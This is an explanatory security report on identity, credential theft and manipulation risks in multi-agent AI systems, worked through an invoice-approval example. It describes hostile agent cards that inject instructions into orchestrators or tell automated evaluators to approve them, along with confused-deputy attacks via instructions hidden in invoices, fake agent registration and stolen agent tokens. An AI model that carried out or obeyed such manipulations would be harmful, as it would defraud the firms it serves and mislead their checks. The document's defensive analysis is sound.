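The survey suggests that openly hostile cards were rare in 2026, but public cards of any kind were rare too. The search would have missed cards on private networks, where a firm's own agents are likely to be. The labels also cover only the text, so a card labeled benign may belong to an agent that misbehaves, or may be an exact copy of an honest card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues did not count how many of the 310 cards were signed, so the survey doesn't show how many publishers use the protection that version 1.0 offers.

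The same team built a filter, SECCARD, that examines a card before the orchestrator uses it. The filter first checks that the required fields are present. Fixed rules then score warning signs such as look-alike characters, private network addresses and unsupported claims of accuracy. Finally, a separate language model, the judge, reads the text and classifies the card as benign, suspicious or malicious. The judge has no tools or memory, so a card that manipulates it gains no direct control over the orchestrator.

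To test the judges, the team altered each of 60 benign cards from the survey in ten ways, one for each class of manipulation they had identified. For each class, the table shows the share of the 60 altered cards caught by GPT-5.5, the best judge overall, and by whichever of the nine judges caught the fewest.

| Manipulation | What the attacker does | GPT-5.5 | Lowest of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | Writes instructions to the orchestrator's model | 100% | 52% |
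| Ranking manipulation | Makes inflated claims in order to be chosen | 100% | 17% |
| Evaluator manipulation | Tells automated checkers to approve the card | 97% | 20% |
| Skill deception | Advertises skills that differ from what the agent does | 98% | 13% |
| Skill chaining | Lists harmless-looking skills that are dangerous together | 98% | 25% |
| Out-of-context skills | Adds skills foreign to the agent's stated purpose | 95% | 18% |
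| Unicode tricks | Disguises text with look-alike characters | 100% | 43% |
| Context pollution | Buries an instruction in harmless text | 92% | 48% |
| URL pivot | Gives a deceptive service address | 93% | 53% |
| Metadata gaps | Leaves fields missing or contradictory | 97% | 27% |

Overall, GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals (1.7%). With so few originals, the true false-positive rate could easily be several times higher. On the full set of 310 public cards, it caught 25 of the 28 that the human readers distrusted and flagged 14 of the 282 benign ones (5.0%), so more than a third of its warnings were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 45.7% of the benign cards, which would make it nearly useless for deciding automatically which agents to admit.

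The choice of judge mattered even more on 260 artificial cards that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to cover the same ten classes. Mistral Nemo, a small open model, caught the fewest at 25.8%, and GPT-5.5 caught the most at 92.3%. This set contained no benign cards, so false-positive rates could not be measured on it. None of the tests measured whether the manipulated cards would have fooled a working orchestrator, or how well the judges would catch cards from an attacker who revises a card until it passes.

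SECCARD mainly checks whether a card is deceptive or dangerous to read. If the fraudster copies the credit bureau's card onto another domain and changes only the service address, the filter may detect little wrong with it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues therefore present signatures and their filter as complements. The firm would check the signature first, because that takes little computation and is exact, and then use the filter on cards from publishers the firm has verified but does not fully trust.

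### False registration

Within a firm, agents may find one another through a registry instead of the open web. OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agent applications gives the example of a fake agent called "Admin Helper", whose name and description lead other agents to treat it as an internal administrator and give it privileged work. The attacker doesn't need to copy an existing agent if other agents infer authority from a name that sounds official.

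Kong and colleagues also describe how an attacker who can't reach a well-protected agent directly can register a weak one and attack through the channels that agents use to communicate. Once the registry lists the weak agent, its messages come from a recognized source. A signed card may make this worse, since the signature would correctly show that the registered agent published the card.

The remedy is mostly in how the firm runs the registry. It can require a named employee to approve each entry, and it can record an agent's permissions in a field that the agent cannot edit. The approval agent and the payment agent do not need discovery, because the firm knows in advance which agent does which job and can configure each one with the keys of the others.

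MCP raises the same issue on the caller's side, because the program requesting access describes itself to the service. Under OAuth, a client normally has to be registered with an authorization server before it can receive a token. MCP's authorization framework supports Dynamic Client Registration, in which a program sends the server its name and the addresses where the server should return users after login, and receives a client ID. If registration is open to everyone, the client ID does not prove who registered, and a hostile program can use the name of a well-known product. When a user recognizes that name on the consent screen and agrees, the server sends the authorization to an address the attacker chose.

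An attacker doesn't need to register or forge an identity to query some MCP servers. SnailSploit's *MCP vs A2A Attack Surface*, a post on a security website, cites a January 2026 scan of 560 MCP servers in which 35% let callers list their tools without authentication.

The November 2025 version of the MCP specification added another method, the client ID metadata document. With this method, the client's ID is a web address, and the document at that address lists the client's name and permitted return addresses. The authorization server fetches the document, confirms that it contains the same ID, and checks the return address in the request against the list. An impostor can still copy a real product's name into a document on another domain, but can't use that product's ID to have authorizations sent to the impostor's own website. The method ties a client to whoever controls a domain, but doesn't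 establish that the client's name is accurate or that the program is safe.

It also has a gap for programs that run on a user's computer. Such a program usually gives a return address on that computer, and any other program there can present the same ID and listen at the same address. The server will fetch the real product's document, find that everything matches, and show the user the real product's name. The specification says that the document cannot prevent this by itself and recommends that servers show users an extra warning.

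## Attacks that pass every identity check

Even if the firm closed all of these gaps, checked a signature on every approval and recorded a trusted key for every outside agent, it could still pay a fraudster. An attacker can use an agent's genuine token by copying it, or mislead the agent into acting with its own credentials. Authentication works as designed in both cases, so the firm needs some other way to stop the payment.

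### Using an agent's token without the agent

OWASP calls one of its scenarios "Persistent Agent Identity Takeover". Applied to the approval agent, it runs like this:

1. Someone leaves the agent's long-lived API token in a cloud storage folder that outsiders can read.
2. The attacker finds the token and uses it to call the firm's invoice register from another computer. The register looks up the token, finds that it belongs to the approval agent, and answers.
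3. The attacker tries the token on other services. Several accept it, because the agent has a formal identity that the whole firm recognizes.
4. The attacker gains further privileges through backend automation pipelines, the scripts that deploy software and move data between systems. A pipeline may have more access than the agent that starts it.
5. The services go on trusting the identity, so the attacker keeps this access until someone revokes or replaces it.

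The attack bypasses the approval agent's model. Suppose the model is instructed to refer every invoice above 20,000 euros to a person, and a filter screens incoming invoices for hidden commands. Both safeguards act on the agent's conversation, so the attacker avoids them by writing an approval for 90,000 euros directly into the register. A limit enforced by the register itself would apply to anyone who presented the token.

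OWASP recommends short-lived credentials for agents, repeated authentication during long sessions, and multi-factor authentication for powerful agent accounts. A token that lasts an hour will often have expired by the time a thief finds it. But OAuth often pairs a short-lived access token with a refresh token, which the client exchanges for new access tokens. A thief who also takes the refresh token may keep access after the first token expires.

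It is less clear what multi-factor authentication would mean for a program. Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI03* (2026), a security company's guide, calls it irrelevant for machine tokens. A second key could serve as the second factor, but it may well be stored in the same folder as the first. A person could confirm each login instead, but this is practical only for rare and important actions. Tying the token to a private key, as DPoP does, addresses the problem of copied tokens more directly.

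Another option is to avoid storing a long-lived secret. In *Preventing Identity and Privilege Abuse in AI Agents*, the developer Velida describes doing this for Biotrackr, a personal health-tracking project with a chat agent on Microsoft's cloud. The agent has its own identity and obtains tokens through a credential that the cloud platform manages, so it stores no password while it runs. The platform typically renews the underlying tokens every 24 hours. A thief could still use a copied token, but would have to copy it from the running system or its traffic and use it before it expired.

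### The theft of the Drift tokens

The best-documented theft of this kind involved Drift, an AI chat agent that the sales software company Salesloft provides for its customers' websites. Customers connected Drift to their other systems, including Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records. Drift held the OAuth tokens for these connections.

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, to investigate, and Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings. From March through June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where the company kept its source code. The attacker downloaded material from several code repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. According to Mandiant's closing summary, the attacker also used GitHub access tokens to search for secrets and took some that were stored in environment variables, the settings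 a program reads when it starts. The attacker then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the customers' OAuth tokens.

CyberScoop pointed out in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account or the AWS environment, or why the tokens were stored there. Those explanations are also missing from the closing summary.

Google's investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker used the tokens to export large volumes of data from Salesforce, beginning by August 8 and continuing until at least August 18. The attacker ran queries to count the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a customer's system, and later searched the exports for AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. The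 investigators judge that collecting such credentials was the main purpose. Support cases are a likely place to find them, since people sometimes paste passwords into requests for help.

On August 9 the attacker also used tokens for the Drift Email integration to read mail in what Google called a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The attacker could reach only accounts that customers had connected to Drift.

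Estimates of the number of victims vary. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organizations. Adversa AI makes the stronger claim that the attackers breached more than 700. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reported that the campaign had compromised hundreds of Salesforce customers. A later article in The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that they were affected. That count is probably too low, because not every company announces a breach.

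To stop the attack, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on August 20, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesloft indicated at first that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe, but on August 28 Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft took the whole product offline on September 5 and brought it back on September 16.

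Salesloft also replaced the OAuth client keys it managed centrally, which invalidated all the affected tokens at once. It could not do this for customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys, so those customers had to revoke each key at the service that issued it.

Drift is a chat agent, but the attackers did not need to deceive its model, and the same theft would have worked against an ordinary calendar program with the same connections. The incident is therefore strong evidence that attackers steal and use agents' credentials, but it provides little evidence about risks specific to language models.

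The Drift breach also differs from one in which several agents share a credential. Drift held many tokens for different customers' systems, and the attacker obtained them together because they were in one environment. If the invoice firm gave each of its 20 agents a separate token but kept all 20 in one poorly protected store, a single break-in would still expose every one. To prevent that, the firm would have to divide the store or bind each token to a key kept elsewhere.

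The same concentration occurs on a smaller scale. Adversa AI notes that an MCP server's configuration can contain credentials for all the tools connected to it, and that an orchestrator may hold the keys of every agent below it. It also cites a 2025 figure from the security company CyberArk of 82 machine identities per human identity in the average enterprise. That ratio gives an idea of how many credentials a firm has to protect, but it doesn't measure how many leak.

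### The confused deputy

An attacker who cannot steal a credential may be able to get its owner to use it, which makes the owner a "confused deputy". In the standard example, from 1988, a compiler had permission to write to a system's billing files, but its users did not. A user could name a billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler would overwrite it. The system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write there, but not whether the user was.

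An agent is a deputy that takes requests in ordinary language and often has access to many systems. In Adversa AI's example, someone asks an agent to export all customer records created before 2020, including social security numbers and payment details, for a "compliance audit". The agent has permission to read the table, so the database receives a valid query from an authorized credential and returns the data.

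If the database checks only the agent's permissions, the requester can use the agent to do things they are not permitted to do themselves. OWASP recommends limiting what an agent may do when it acts for a user, and checking that the user is authorized to make the request. The agent can then do only what both it and the requester are permitted to do. In Adversa AI's example, this would give the requester no more data than they could have obtained without the agent.

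The rule works well for the compiler problem, but it doesn't stop a fraudster who hides an instruction in an invoice. The person who asked the agent to process the invoice may be a finance clerk who is allowed to have invoices approved. The fraudster made no request and only wrote some of the text the agent read. Approving the false invoice is within both the clerk's and the agent's permissions, so the check succeeds. OWASP gives a similar example for office assistants, in which a planted instruction makes the assistant corrupt sales records under the identity of the user it works for.

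For such cases, the firm needs controls that depend on the action and on where the agent got its information. It could require a person to confirm the first payment to any new supplier, or prevent an agent that has just read an outside document from changing bank details. These controls also slow legitimate work, so the firm would probably reserve them for actions that are costly or hard to reverse.

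A misled agent can also give an attacker real credentials. In an OWASP scenario named "Agent Identity Spoofing", an attacker compromises an agent that sets up accounts for new employees and uses its permissions to create fraudulent ones. Despite the scenario's name, the real agent creates these accounts. They look legitimate to every other system, and they keep working after the firm repairs the agent unless someone finds and deletes them.

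### Identity and Privilege Abuse in OWASP's top ten

OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agent applications covers these problems under ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse. According to Velida's account of the entry, an agent's identity includes its defined persona and any authentication material that represents it. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* lists five common patterns. The table applies them to the invoice firm and pairs each with a suitable control.

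| Pattern | How it could happen in the firm | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Unscoped privilege inheritance | The orchestrator hands the purchasing agent its own full access so that it can place one order | A short-lived token that covers only that order |
| Memory-based privilege retention | The approval agent keeps a manager's login in memory and uses it in a later session for someone else | Separate sessions, with memory wiped between tasks |
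| Cross-agent trust exploitation | The purchasing agent passes on a plausible payment instruction, and the payment agent obeys it | A new authorization check for every payment |
| Time of check to time of use | The approval agent clears a payment in the morning, and the supplier's bank details change before the money leaves | A second check at the moment of payment |
| Synthetic identity injection | Someone registers a fake "Admin Helper" that other agents trust | Human approval of new registrations |

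Only the fake "Admin Helper" depends on a false identity. The other four attacks can happen when every agent is what it claims to be, so better authentication alone would not prevent them.

Cross-agent trust is the pattern closest to the confused deputy, because the payment agent has the authority and the purchasing agent only has to persuade it. OWASP describes a version in which an attacker passes a request back and forth between interdependent agents until the system grants extra access on the assumption that an earlier agent has already validated the request. Each agent may act reasonably given its assumptions about the others, but the error is that none of them repeats the check.

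ASI03 is loosely defined. PointGuard AI's five patterns don't include simple token theft, but Sotiropoulos and colleagues introduce the risk with leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. Adversa AI has a different set of five categories, one of which is token theft, with Drift as its main example. An "ASI03 incident" may therefore involve either stolen credentials or a misled agent, and a firm needs to know which before it chooses a remedy.

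In Velida's project, Biotrackr, all of the chat agent's tools are read-only, so a hidden instruction could not make the model delete anything through them. But the agent's software also saves conversations, so its identity has permission to write to a database. Someone who stole the database token could do everything that permission allows, including operations for which the model has no tool. Removing tools restricts only the model, so limiting what a thief could do requires narrowing the permission.

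Velida also lists gaps that remain in the project even though the agent has its own identity. A token names the agent and the service it is for, but not the purpose or the conversation, and the database permission lasts until someone removes it. All sessions share one temporary store of tool results, so if there were several users, one could receive data fetched for another. This is harmless for now because Biotrackr has only one user.

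To add the missing purpose, OWASP proposes binding each token to a signed intent, which states who may use the token, with which service, for what purpose and in which session. The service would reject any request that did not match the intent. The payment agent could not then use a token for paying 18,000 euros on invoice 4471 to pay invoice 5120, even if its model generated a request to do so.

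How well this works depends on who writes the intent. If the firm's ordering system writes it when an employee places the order, a line hidden in the supplier's invoice can't change it. If the approval agent's model writes it after reading the invoice, the fraudster can influence it before anyone signs it, and the signature will then protect the fraudster's version. A vague intent can be a problem even without an attacker. Adversa AI describes an agent that is told to prepare for a customer meeting and retrieves confidential legal correspondence that mentions the customer. The agent has permission to read the files, and "prepare for the meeting" is too broad an intent to rule them out.

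### Detecting an impostor by its behavior

Even when an agent's credential is valid, its behavior may show that something is wrong. OWASP's advice on impersonation includes behavioral profiling, in which a second model learns how an agent normally acts and looks for deviations. Its playbook suggests comparing logins with past access records, watching for unexpected changes of role, and flagging privileged actions outside an agent's usual scope. OWASP gives no detection or false-alarm rates for these checks, so a firm would have to measure both on its own agents before relying on them.

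Adversa AI makes the stronger claim that the use of stolen tokens is nearly indistinguishable from an agent's legitimate activity and that "only behavioral anomaly detection can catch it". It proposes specific alarms, such as one for a bulk export within five minutes of a series of counting queries, and another for an agent that opens more than three times as many objects as its task requires. These are reasonable starting points, but Adversa AI doesn't report how often they would catch a thief or interrupt a legitimate agent.

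The Drift thefts, Adversa AI's example, don't fit the claim very well because the attacker made little effort to look like Drift. Of the 20 internet addresses that Larsen and colleagues published, 18 were exit nodes of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. One of the attacker's programs used the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0" when connecting to Salesforce. Clari/Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of addresses and that they should treat a successful login from any other address as suspect.

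A service that enforced such a list would have refused those requests without needing a model of normal behavior, and it would have raised few false alarms as long as Salesloft kept the list up to date. A more careful thief could have sent the requests from Drift's own cloud environment, which the attacker had already entered, and the requests might then have come from an approved address. Profiling is more useful against that thief, who would still have to export far more data than Drift normally does.

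A misled agent is harder to detect in this way because it runs on the right machine, connects from the right address and uses its usual tools. If the approval agent approves one false invoice among hundreds of real ones, the invoice may be the only unusual thing. An ordinary fraud check could flag the new supplier or the odd amount without using any information about the agent. If the second model reads the same invoice to judge whether the approval was normal, the hidden instruction may mislead that model too.

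Honest agents also change their behavior, for example when the firm edits their instructions, moves them to a new model or closes its accounts at the end of the year. As with forged approvals, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. If each of the 20 agents makes 2,000 tool calls a day and the profiler wrongly flags 0.5% of them, the firm gets 200 false alarms a day. The firm could reduce that number by checking only payments and changes of access, but it would then miss a thief who only reads data.

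Model fingerprinting, a narrower form of profiling, compares an unknown system's answers to a set of questions with those of known models, which differ in wording, knowledge and habits. Even a perfect fingerprint would identify only the model, not the agent. Among the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied, it could distinguish Ash, a Kimi agent, from Doug, but not Doug from Mira, because those two ran on the same Claude model. An impostor that rented access to that model would match both.

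A firm could try to fingerprint the whole agent, since its instructions, memory and tools also affect its answers. This might tell Doug and Mira apart. But the fingerprint would change whenever their owner edited the instructions or the agents stored new memories. An attacker who copied an agent's files could also run a duplicate that behaves in much the same way.

Neither kind of fingerprint would help in the two cases where the credential is real. A thief who uses the approval agent's token sends requests directly to the firm's services, so there is no model to test. If the firm tested the approval agent, it would get the right answers, because the real agent would still be running. A misled agent would also pass the test. Fingerprinting could expose an impostor that runs on the wrong model, or a supplier that has quietly switched to a cheaper one.

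## The OWASP entry on reusing non-human identities

If a purchasing agent and an approval agent run under the same service account, the purchasing agent can pose as the approval agent without stealing a token. OWASP calls sharing an account this way non-human identity (NHI) reuse, and lists it ninth, as NHI9:2025, in its Non-Human Identities Top 10, which covers the risks of service accounts, API keys and other NHIs.

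### Who wrote the list and how it ranks risks

The contributors were security experts from Astrix Security, Palo Alto, Torch Security, Snyk and Orca. Skverer (2025) writes in *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10* that they reviewed data from real breaches, analysed industry reports and drew on their own experience. All five companies sell security products, and The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025), an article from a commercial partner of the site, advertises an Astrix dashboard that measures compliance with the list. The contributors therefore have an interest in persuading firms that the subject is urgent, though firms can follow most of their advice without buying anything.

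The 2025 edition is still current. That December, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released a separate list of the ten main risks for agent applications, which does not replace the 2025 edition.

*ランキング基準*, an unofficial Japanese translation of OWASP's page on ranking criteria, describes four scores from 1 to 3 for each risk. A higher score always means more danger.

| Criterion | A risk scores 3 if | Assumption behind the score |
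|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | It is easy to exploit | The organization already has the weakness, and the attacker knows enough to use it |
| Prevalence | The weakness is widespread | Existing defences do not count |
| Detectability | The weakness is hard to find | The organization has ordinary detection tools |
| Technical impact | The damage is severe | The worst case happens |

The method deliberately leaves out how likely any particular attack is and anything specific to one organization, so ninth place is a poor guide to how much a given firm should worry about reuse. Reuse is hardly a risk at the invoice firm if each of its 20 agents has its own identity, but it may be the firm's most urgent problem if all 20 share one account. The scale is also coarse. Adding the four scores, for example, would give only nine possible totals, from 4 to 12, so at least two of the ten risks would tie.

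The order still has some meaning because it reflects the judgment of people who see many companies' systems. They put the failure to remove old identities first and leaked secrets second. Ranking reuse below these seems sensible, because it determines only how far an attacker can go after a leak or a break-in somewhere else.

### What NHI9 covers

Non-human identity (NHI) reuse means using the same identity for several applications, services or components. Orca Security adds that this is risky "even when deployed together", so the purchasing and approval agents would still count as a case of reuse if the firm installed them on one machine as parts of a single invoice system.

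Resilient Cyber's *OWASP NHI Top 10* lists OWASP's three example scenarios. In the first, several programs use one service account in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. In the second, applications share an API key. In the third, an organization reuses a cloud credential, such as an AWS role, across different services and resources.

In all three, the attacker breaks into the weakest program and uses its identity to reach everything the other programs can access with it. The example in Astrix Security's *OWASP NHI Top 10* is an API key that two small services share, so a breach of either exposes both. *Safeguarding non-human identities* (Olivier, 2025) describes a key for internal services that someone also left in the code of a public-facing app. Anyone who extracted the key could call every internal service that accepted it.

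Firms mostly share identities because it saves work. Olivier gives the example of a team that creates one "default" service account and uses it for dozens of services. Resilient Cyber points out that tailoring permissions to each identity is complicated, so organizations use a few identities with broad permissions instead.

OWASP recommends giving each application or service a unique identity in each environment, granting it only the permissions it needs, and regularly reviewing how the identities are used. Only unique identities end the reuse. Narrower permissions limit the damage if an attacker obtains a shared identity, and a review may reveal unrecorded sharing, for instance when two unrelated programs send requests with the same key.

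### Overprivilege, poor isolation and human use

Three other entries on the list are easy to confuse with reuse. NHI5 covers identities with more permissions than they need, NHI8 covers identities that cross between environments such as testing and production, and NHI10 covers people using identities meant for software. Each can occur without the others, as these examples from the invoice firm show.

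| Entry | Example that falls under this entry alone | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| NHI5, Overprivileged NHI | The approval agent has its own account, but the account can also delete supplier records, which the agent never needs to do | Remove the permission |
| NHI8, Environment Isolation | The test version and the live version of the payment agent use the same key | Issue a separate key for testing |
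| NHI9, NHI Reuse | A reporting agent and a reminder agent share an account that can only read the invoice register, which is all that either needs | Give each agent its own account |
| NHI10, Human Use of NHI | An administrator logs in with the payment agent's key to repeat a failed payment | Have the administrator use a personal account |

Real cases rarely fit a single category. The Hacker News illustrates NHI8 with the Midnight Blizzard group's attack on Microsoft, in which an OAuth application meant for testing had high privileges in production. That application was overprivileged as well as badly isolated.

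Reusing an identity usually leads to overprivilege. An account shared by two agents must have every permission that either one needs, so at least one agent gets too many unless their needs are identical. Giving each agent its own account ends the reuse, but the excess permissions remain unless the firm removes them. If it creates 20 new accounts and copies the old permissions into each, an attacker who steals any one account can do as much as before.

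Sources differ on the boundary between NHI8 and NHI9. Olivier separates them by limiting reuse to different applications or services. Astrix also counts use across several environments as reuse, so by its definition the payment agent's shared test key would fall under both entries. The disagreement matters little in practice because OWASP's advice under either entry is to use separate identities for each environment.

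### What should count as one agent

Applications and services in conventional software are fairly easy to count, but it is less obvious where one agent ends and another begins. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, recommends classifying identities by the actor they belong to and, separately, by the credentials the actor uses. An approval agent with an API key for the invoice register and a certificate for the archive still has one identity, much as a person with a passport and a driver's license is one person. To find reuse, the firm has to establish which actor or actors each key belongs to, because counting keys will not reveal it.

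If the firm might ever need to stop one program or change its permissions without affecting another, the firm needs some way to tell the two apart.

Suppose the firm runs five copies of the approval agent at the end of each month to clear a backlog. The copies have the same instructions, tools and permissions and form one service, so a shared identity is consistent with OWASP's advice. An attacker who breaks into one copy gains no permissions beyond that copy's own. But each copy reads different invoices, and if one reads a hidden instruction, the firm will want to shut down that copy and keep the other four running. The best arrangement is probably one identity for the agent, which determines its permissions, and a separate short-lived credential for each running copy. If the firm later assigns the copies to different subsidiaries, they will need access to different data, so each should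 have its own identity.

Replicas also complicate the evidence about reuse. AWS gives a role to a virtual machine through an instance profile. Orca Security scanned its customers' cloud systems and found that 13% of organizations had at least one privileged instance profile serving more than 50 machines. Orca presents this as a sign that reuse is common, but the machines could be running different programs or copies of the same one, and the count does not distinguish between the two. Orca also found that 11% of these profiles had administrative privileges, which would be dangerous in either case.

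A sub-agent should get a separate credential for each task. For example, the approval agent might start a sub-agent to read a 60-page supplier contract and report the payment terms, a job that takes 40 seconds. The sub-agent only needs to read one file, but if it borrows the approval agent's credential, it can also approve invoices, and a sentence hidden in the contract might cause it to do so. Its own credential should cover only that contract, record which agent started the sub-agent, and expire when the job ends.

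Giving a sub-agent its own credential helps against a break-in only if the sub-agent runs separately from its parent. Sometimes a sub-agent is a second conversation inside the same program, with the parent's key in the same memory. An attacker who takes over that program gets both identities. The harness can still give the second conversation fewer tools, which limits what a misled model can do.

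Giving one agent a single identity is not reuse in OWASP's sense, even if the agent serves many users. But if 300 employees ask the payment agent to pay bills, its identity alone does not show who made each request or which payments that person was allowed to request. If the agent logged in as each employee, its actions would look like theirs. Each request should therefore carry both the agent's identity and the employee's. A server can issue a token that names the pair when a session begins and let it expire afterwards, so the firm does not need 6,000 accounts to cover every pairing of its 20 agents and 300 employees.

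Even if the purchasing and approval agents run on the same language model, they need separate identities, because they have different jobs and must not use each other's permissions. The model is a component, like the operating system, so the approval agent keeps its identity when the firm moves it to a newer model, though the firm may want to test it again before restoring its permissions. If both agents call the model through a single API key from its developer, that key is reused in OWASP's sense. The harm would usually be smaller than with a shared payment account, since a thief could use the key to run up the firm's bill but not to approve an invoice.

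### How many organizations share identities among agents

The best-documented figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance's January 2026 online survey. According to Business Wire, it received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells access management for software, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that only 15% of respondents said their organizations did not use agents in production, so most had practical experience with them.

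ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that 43% of organizations in that survey relied on shared service accounts for their agents, 52% used workload identities, and 31% let agents operate under the identities of human users. These shares add up to 126%, so some organizations must use more than one method. Because the 43% includes any organization where some sharing occurs, the proportion of agents that share an account could be much lower. The figure also doesn't show whether the agents share accounts with one another or with older software. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about six percentage points in either direction.

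In a second Cloud Security Alliance survey, conducted with the identity company Strata, the three most common ways for agents to authenticate were static API keys, usernames with passwords, and shared service accounts. The Cloud Security Alliance describes all three as outdated. Static keys are easy to share, but their use does not show that agents share them, because a firm can issue a different key to each agent.

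The Nexus Guard's post *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials* reports a similar figure from a 2026 survey of more than 900 executives and practitioners, which it attributes to AGAT Software. The figure is the share of technical teams that rely on shared API keys for authentication between agents, although the title presents it as a share of agents. It may include some arrangements that OWASP would not call reuse, such as two agents that share a key only to recognize each other, where neither uses the other's identity to reach a third system. In the same survey, 21.9% treated agents as independent entities with their own identities and access.

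Research by Entro Security in 2025 counted identities instead of organizations. According to NHI Management Group's account of it, 60% of non-human identities were each used by more than one application. This measure is closer to what NHI9 describes, but it covers every kind of software, and the figure for agents may differ.

Sharing seems to be common, because the two surveys that give a percentage for agents both report figures a little above 40%. But they measure slightly different things, and companies in this business have a commercial reason to publicize high figures. None of the surveys establishes how many agents share an identity or how often the shared identity has permissions that matter.

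### Whether the list renames an old problem

When OWASP published the list, a commenter in the discussion *OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10 (2025)* on the technology forum Hacker News wrote that it "just seems to be about regular service accounts". This is largely true of NHI9. Administrators were sharing service accounts and API keys long before language models could use tools, and none of OWASP's three scenarios requires an agent.

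The list's supporters mostly concede this. Resilient Cyber acknowledges that experienced practitioners may find many of the risks familiar, but argues that the difficulty is the number of identities and applying simple advice to large, old systems. In ReversingLabs' *OWASP NHI Top 10*, Dwayne McDaniel says that security teams have spent 30 to 40 years issuing credentials to machines as if they were humans, although machines cannot use protections such as biometrics. On his account, the problem is old because nobody has solved it, which is a reasonable argument for a list even if it contains nothing new.

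Agents also make shared accounts riskier. A conventional program uses only the permissions its code calls for, unless an attacker takes control of it. With an agent, anyone who can get text in front of the model may be able to use any permission the agent has a tool for. A reporting program that shares an account with the payment system may go years without using its permission to make payments. If an agent that can run arbitrary commands does the reporting from the same account, one misleading document could be enough to trigger a payment.

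*We Are Fixing the Wrong Problem in Non-Human Identity Security*, an essay published by the Cloud Security Alliance, objects to governing non-human identities with "user-centric models that were never designed for autonomous systems", and treats the OWASP list as a useful but limited warning. OWASP advises giving every application its own identity and reviewing it regularly. That suits an account that lasts for years, but the identity of the sub-agent that reads a contract for 40 seconds would expire before anyone reviewed it.

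### The objection from sprawl

A more practical objection is that giving every agent its own identity would leave firms with more identities than they can manage. Software identities already outnumber human ones by 17 to 1 in typical organizations according to Olivier, and by 50 to 1 according to Orca Security. The estimates differ partly because there is no agreed way to count them. Orca compared cloud roles and service accounts with the human users of the same cloud systems.

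OWASP's own ranking strengthens the objection, because its top risk is improper offboarding, the failure to remove unneeded identities. A firm that splits one shared account into 20 will eventually have 19 more to remove, so reducing reuse, the ninth risk, could increase the first. The Hacker News reports that more than half of organizations have no formal process for removing non-human identities. Orca found that 47% of organizations using AWS had at least one outside-service role that had gone unused for 90 days.

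Many firms also lack a reliable list of their agents. In a survey announced by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 82% of enterprises had AI agents they did not know about. In the survey with Strata, only 21% of organizations kept a real-time registry of agents, and 8% had no registry. A firm cannot issue a proper identity to an agent it does not know about. Sharing accounts makes agents harder to count, because an unknown agent that uses an existing account leaves no new account for anyone to notice.

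Olivier answers that people need not create the identities by hand, because Kubernetes, cloud platforms and standards such as SPIFFE can issue them automatically. If the identities also expire automatically, nobody has to remember to remove them. People still have to manage the rules about who may do what, but there are far fewer rules than identities. Suppose the firm runs its 20 agents in both testing and production, and they start 500 sub-agents a day. That makes 40 lasting identities and more than 180,000 temporary ones a year. But if the sub-agents do only six kinds of work, the firm has 40 sets of permissions and six templates to review.

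Shared identities also make credentials harder to replace. NHI Management Group notes that replacing one shared credential can break many services at once. Before the firm could change the password on an account that all 20 agents use, it would have to find every place where the password is stored and update them together. That work gives teams a reason to delay the change, and the old password stays valid until they make it.

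The objection is strongest for older systems. NHI Management Group acknowledges that separating identities often adds operational overhead, and that the usual remedies tend to fail where old applications or hardcoded passwords force several services to share one identity. If the firm's accounting package allows only one API user, the 20 agents cannot each have their own login. The firm could put a gateway in front of the package to authenticate each agent separately, with only the gateway holding the login, but an attacker who broke into the gateway would then have all the access that login gives.

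A firm that cannot give all its agents separate identities at once should start with those whose combined permissions would let them bypass a control. The purchasing, approval and payment agents come first because together they can order, approve and pay for goods that do not exist. The reporting and reminder agents can be separated later because they only read the same register.

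## How a shared identity enlarges a compromise

Security engineers use the term blast radius for everything an attacker can reach after one compromise. The argument that a shared identity enlarges it runs as follows:

1. A shared identity must carry every permission that any of its users needs.
2. An attacker who takes over any one of those users can use the identity.
3. The services that accept the identity cannot tell its users apart, so they give each of them its full permissions.
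4. Therefore, an attacker who takes over the weakest user can reach everything that all of them can reach.

Suppose the firm's reminder agent, which emails people about overdue invoices, shares an account with the payment agent. An attacker who runs code inside the reminder agent can then reach the bank, even if the firm has protected the payment agent carefully.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because an agent whose identity lacked a permission it needed would stop working. The second is weaker if the attacker only misleads the agent's model, because the model can use only the tools it has. The third fails if a service also checks something else, such as which machine each request comes from. The machine's address then acts as a second identity, so the agents no longer fully share one.

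### Expected exposure for 20 agents

Suppose each of the firm's 20 agents needs five resources, such as folders or database tables, that no other agent needs. Suppose also that each agent has an independent 2% chance of being compromised in a year. The 2% is an illustrative assumption, not a measured rate.

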